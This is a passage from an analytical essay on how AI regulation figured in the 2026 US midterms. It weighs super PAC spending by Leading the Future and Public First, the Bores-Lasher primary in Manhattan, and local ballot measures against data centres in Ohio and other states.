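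However, the two leading candidates barely differed on the issue. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He also said in a debate that he would regulate AI better than Bores because no big AI company was backing him. Some people may therefore have voted against Bores because they distrusted the AI industry.

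Two networks of super PACs made that attack possible. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light national rules for AI. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The other, Public First, wants stricter rules and receives money indirectly from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

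Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, which Scripps News (2026) confirmed from Federal Election Commission (FEC) records. Sources disagree about how much Public First spent supporting him. NDTV Profit reports $15 million, but HR NEWS (2026) reports $13.2 million, based on FEC filings, and Transformer and NOTUS also give about $13 million. The lower figure fits better with Transformer's report that pro-safety groups spent more than $19 million in total. That total includes $3.3 million from a committee funded by a cryptocurrency executive and $2.5 million from one backed partly by AI workers, which leaves about $13 million for Public First.

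Bores had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him, and he still lost. One explanation is that Lasher had strong backing that had little to do with AI. He used to work for Jerry Nadler, the retiring member of Congress, and both Nadler and the state's governor endorsed him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher. When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, the prediction market Kalshi already gave Lasher a 61% chance of winning and Bores 10%.

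Another explanation is that the attack backfired. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him. By the day before the vote, Kalshi's odds had risen to 31% for Bores, but they had also risen to 68% for Lasher, so Bores may have gained mainly because weaker candidates fell out of contention.

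The published polls are inconclusive. In March, each of the two networks gave its own poll to Transformer, which compared them in *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. Emerson College Polling (2026) surveyed 425 likely voters in May, and AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, surveyed 416 Democrats aged 50 or over soon afterwards.

| Date | Source | Bores | Lasher |
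|---|---|---|---|
| March | Public First's poll | 20% | 19% |
| March | Leading the Future's poll | 11% | 6% |
| 16–17 May | Emerson College Polling | 20% | 22% |
| 27 May–1 June | AARP (aged 50 or over) | 21% | 32% |
| 23 June | Result | 35% | 39% |

Both March polls had Bores ahead of Lasher, when the two networks had spent only $2.55 million combined. Most of the AI money arrived later, and during those months Lasher overtook him. That makes it harder to claim that a fight over AI raised Bores's support, though even this conclusion is shaky because the March polls came from interested parties and differ by nine points on his support. The timing also doesn't show that the money hurt Bores, because Lasher's endorsements and Bloomberg's millions were reaching voters too.

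None of these polls shows whether AI decided anyone's vote. AARP asked people to choose the issue that mattered most to their vote from a list of eleven, and 49% chose threats to democracy. The list did not include AI or an option to name another issue. No public poll seems to have asked voters in the district how much AI affected their choice.

Some of Bores's volunteers reported that voters were surprisingly willing to talk about humans losing control of AI, and one estimated that about 90% of the people who stopped had a full conversation about it. These reports are anecdotes from committed supporters, who chose the subject themselves and met only people willing to stop. A voter who worries about "losing control" of AI may be thinking of misuse by employers or governments rather than extinction. Talking to a volunteer on the street is also even easier than agreeing to a petition in a survey.

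Before the vote, Brad Carson, who chairs Public First, warned against reading too much into the result, but he also argued that a very narrow defeat would prove that regulation had political support. By that standard, only a heavy defeat would have counted against his view. The result shows that a candidate can win a third of the vote in a wealthy Manhattan district with AI regulation as his main issue, but not how many of those voters chose him for that reason.

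The results of Utah's primaries on the same day were no clearer. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his state Senate primary. The Republican congressman Blake Moore also won, although his challenger had made Moore's failure to oppose a huge data centre a central issue.

### What the super PACs' win rates measure

Both networks claimed success after November. By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won (59%). Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won (85%), with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published the figures.

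These percentages mostly reflect which races each network chose. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50% chance can expect 42 winners even if its adverts persuade nobody. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, and its 41 wins are about what a group could expect from such a list.

Its results in close races were much worse. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, citing WIRED, most of the candidates it backed in these races lost. They included Republicans in Montana and North Carolina who had each received more than $500,000 in support. These defeats are also weak evidence about AI, because the candidates were Republicans in competitive seats in a strongly Democratic year.

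The win rate also covers only the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported, so it omits the network's most expensive known primary, in which it opposed Bores. Counting his defeat as a win would add one to the network's record, although Lasher promised much the same AI rules.

Voters often could not have known that the adverts had anything to do with AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes commercials in which the two networks praised one candidate's loyalty to President Trump and another's stand against drug companies. In New York, Leading the Future attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir. Such adverts could win an election without changing anyone's opinion about AI. The choice of subjects suggests that strategists with millions to spend on defending light regulation doubted that it would win votes.

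Both networks put most of their money into primaries. According to an analysis of FEC records by The Intercept, reported by HR NEWS, they spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The Intercept says the industry pulled back once it saw how unpopular data centres and AI had become.

Research on campaigning suggests another reason. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published a meta-analysis of 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that campaign contact, such as canvassing, phone calls and post, has no effect on which candidate people choose in general elections. They did find effects in primaries and in campaigns over ballot measures. Most voters in a general election already prefer a candidate because of the party label, but candidates in a primary all share the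 same label, so a leaflet or an advert may be one of the few sources of information a voter has about them.

In a Republican primary for Congress in Montana, Al Olszewski lost by 30 points after a Leading the Future committee spent $877,000 on adverts for his opponent. Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times that no grassroots candidate could compete with that kind of money. He might have lost anyway. Few of the experiments tested television advertising. In the Bores race, the effects of large spending on both sides may have partly cancelled out.

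### Checking the sums

The Intercept's figures for primaries and general elections show that the two networks had spent about $59 million directly on congressional candidates by 26 October, but the networks' totals reported after the election add up to at least $117 million. Late spending may explain part of the gap. The totals may also include running costs, adverts about issues, transfers to other committees and state contests, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida. The $117 million is therefore not a reliable measure of what the networks spent on persuading voters in congressional races.

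Reports also differ on how much AI-linked committees spent in South Carolina, where Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future's network spent more than $4.1 million backing her. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the figure at $4.8 million, which UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* explains is the combined spending of American Mission and Building the Future. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports over $2 million, but counts only American Mission.

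The Intercept's analysis of FEC records fits this explanation. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, 31% of it in competitive races, so Graham could have received at most about $2.3 million from the committees in that analysis. The rest must have come either from a committee the analysis left out or in the last week of the campaign. The outlets' totals of $4.1 million and $4.8 million may differ only because they checked at different times, as committees report late spending day by day.

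### What the money was for

Winning seats may not have been the main aim. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, said such spending is partly a signal to other politicians (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Leading the Future wanted legislators to know that anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input could become a target, while Public First wanted them to know they could count on its support.

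The AI super PAC was modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC of the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and he lost. To find out whether the AI super PAC frightened legislators, researchers would need to look at which bills legislators proposed or dropped afterwards, since election results don't measure this.

The early signs are not good for Leading the Future. Donalds publicly supported state AI regulation, which its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main recipients of its money, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after employees at his company protested. Still, the network mainly wants to stop new laws, so it needs only enough allies in Congress to block them.

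### Local votes on data centres

Ballot measures record opinion on a single issue better than candidate elections do, because a Republican can vote to ban data centres and still vote for every Republican on the ballot. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts are higher, partly because some cover the whole year. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a tally of 46 of 47 decisions in favour of limits.

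The only exception in every count is Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that voters there rejected a requirement for public hearings before the local government approved large industrial projects.

Ohio had 21 of the measures, and WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists them with unofficial results. Voters opposed data centres in all 21. The measures were in 18 communities, one of which, Wilmington, voted separately on four pieces of land. Eleven of the measures were bans, and most of those covered only large data centres. The table shows how the texts varied.

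| Place | What the measure does | Vote in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Trenton | Bans data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power | 80% |
| Piqua | Bans data centres that use more than 25 megawatts at peak demand | 67% |
| Perry | Makes developers who want tax incentives post a bond to back their promises on jobs and tax revenue, and sets noise rules | 87% |
| Grove City | Requires a citywide vote on any development that covers 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day | 54.6% |

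The margins overstate how much the wider public opposes data centres. Bans won an average of about 73% of the vote in the Ohio towns that voted on them, but in a poll of Ohio adults reported in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), 55% opposed data centres in their communities and 57% supported legal restrictions. Measures tend to reach the ballot where a project is planned and residents are already organised, so these towns, like the super PACs' candidates, were not a random sample. The towns were also small. In Pataskala, the ban passed by 5,418 votes to 1,941. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes on such measures nationwide, whereas nearly 4.6 million people voted in Ohio alone.

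Even so, campaigning took far more effort than answering a poll. Residents started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). In Trenton, a group of neighbours collected the signatures for a data centre ban, and the state chamber of commerce and a developer gave money to the campaign against it. Four in five voters chose the ban even though, according to WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026), the city had promised residents a year without its general property tax, cheaper gym membership and millions of dollars for schools if the data centres went ahead.

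Some voters also removed the officials responsible. In Piqua, at least 70% voted to remove each of three city commissioners after the commission had approved a data centre for Meta, and in Urbana 73% voted to remove the mayor. This is some of the clearest evidence from 2026 that people will vote against politicians over a project connected with AI. But the Piqua commissioners had used an emergency procedure to skip the usual three readings, and one who had opposed the project said in WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) that residents who came to speak had been ignored and mocked. People may have been as angry about how the commission handled the decision as about the data centre.

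### Were these votes about AI?

Ohio's measures limit data centers by megawatts, acres, gallons and noise rather than by what the computers do. Piqua's ban covers buildings used mainly for "digital information services", which would include film streaming and photo storage. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

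Campaigners also gave mostly local reasons. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, was concerned about farmland and said she did not oppose AI in general. WVXU's environment reporter attributed the results largely to electricity bills, along with noise, pollution, water and secrecy. These accounts are consistent with the August survey, in which only 13% of opponents mentioned distrust of AI or its industry.

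The effects of a local ban also give reason to doubt that fear of AI was the main motive. A ban in Trenton protects residents from noise and heavy demand for water, but it does almost nothing to make AI safer, because the company can build somewhere else. A person who fears job losses or extinction would gain little from the ban, though she might still vote for it as a protest.

The Ohio results are weak evidence that voters disliked data centres more than other big projects. The three measures with the least support, in Grove City and two townships, covered large developments in general and won 53% to 60% of the vote. Ohio measures aimed only at data centres won at least 61%. The opponents' only defeat nationwide, in Harwood, was also over a general rule. If people objected only to size, noise and traffic, both kinds of measure should have done about equally well. But these were different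 towns with different projects nearby, and some voters may have feared that a general rule would also hold up housing or factories.

### Two readings of November

Critics of the AI industry saw the midterms as a revolt against it. Bores said that allying with its worst parts was "kryptonite" for a campaign. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran adverts that called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and won back a Senate seat. Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium on data centres and unseated Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas. Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in California, who had both written state AI legislation, won House seats.

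Slade and colleagues, who write for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, found at least 47 winning congressional candidates who supported a national moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from the other party. This list has the same flaw as a super PAC's win rate, because it leaves out how many moratorium supporters lost and how Democrats without that policy did in similar seats.

Another explanation is that voters turned against the president's party everywhere, for reasons such as prices and the war with Iran, and the industry's allies lost as a result. Ohio allows a rough check. Trump won the national popular vote by about 1.5 points in 2024 and Ohio by about 11. In 2026 Democrats led the national House vote by 14 points, a swing of about 15.5, and Brown beat Husted by 50% to 45.1%, a swing of about 16 from Trump's margin. Brown therefore did almost exactly as well as expected from the national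 swing, even though he campaigned against data centres in the state with the most ballot measures about them.

In South Carolina the same swing would have cut an 18-point Republican lead to between 2 and 3 points, so it does not fully explain Graham's defeat. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, had a wide-ranging technology policy that included protecting children online, but a single Senate race also depends on the candidates' other strengths and weaknesses.

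These comparisons are crude because they compare presidential votes with votes for Congress. They also cannot detect an effect that was the same everywhere. If Trump's support for data centres lost Republicans two points in every state, those points would be part of the national swing and Ohio would not stand out. The comparisons are still evidence against the claim that campaigning on data centres gave Brown a large extra advantage.

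The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation that favours light regulation, cites an October poll in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. It also cites exit polls in which 55% of Ohio voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, compared with 57% in Texas, 53% in Mississippi and 56% in early national figures. If local fights over data centres had driven these answers, Ohio should have been well above the national figure.

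Some Republicans nevertheless accept part of the critics' account. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the party's message on AI had put voters off and that promising to beat China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to.

The chance to cast a protest vote might also have brought out people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Ohio's turnout was its highest since 1990, as WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) reports, but voters in most of the state had no data centre measure to decide. Comparing turnout in towns with a measure to that in similar towns without one would be more informative.

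The high turnout has made the campaigners' next step harder. The volunteer group Conserve Ohio wants a statewide vote in 2027 on banning data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. It needs valid signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast for governor, so the requirement has risen from 413,387 to about 459,000. An organiser estimated in November that the group had about 150,000. If the proposal reaches the ballot, people in towns with no data centre planned nearby will vote on it too.
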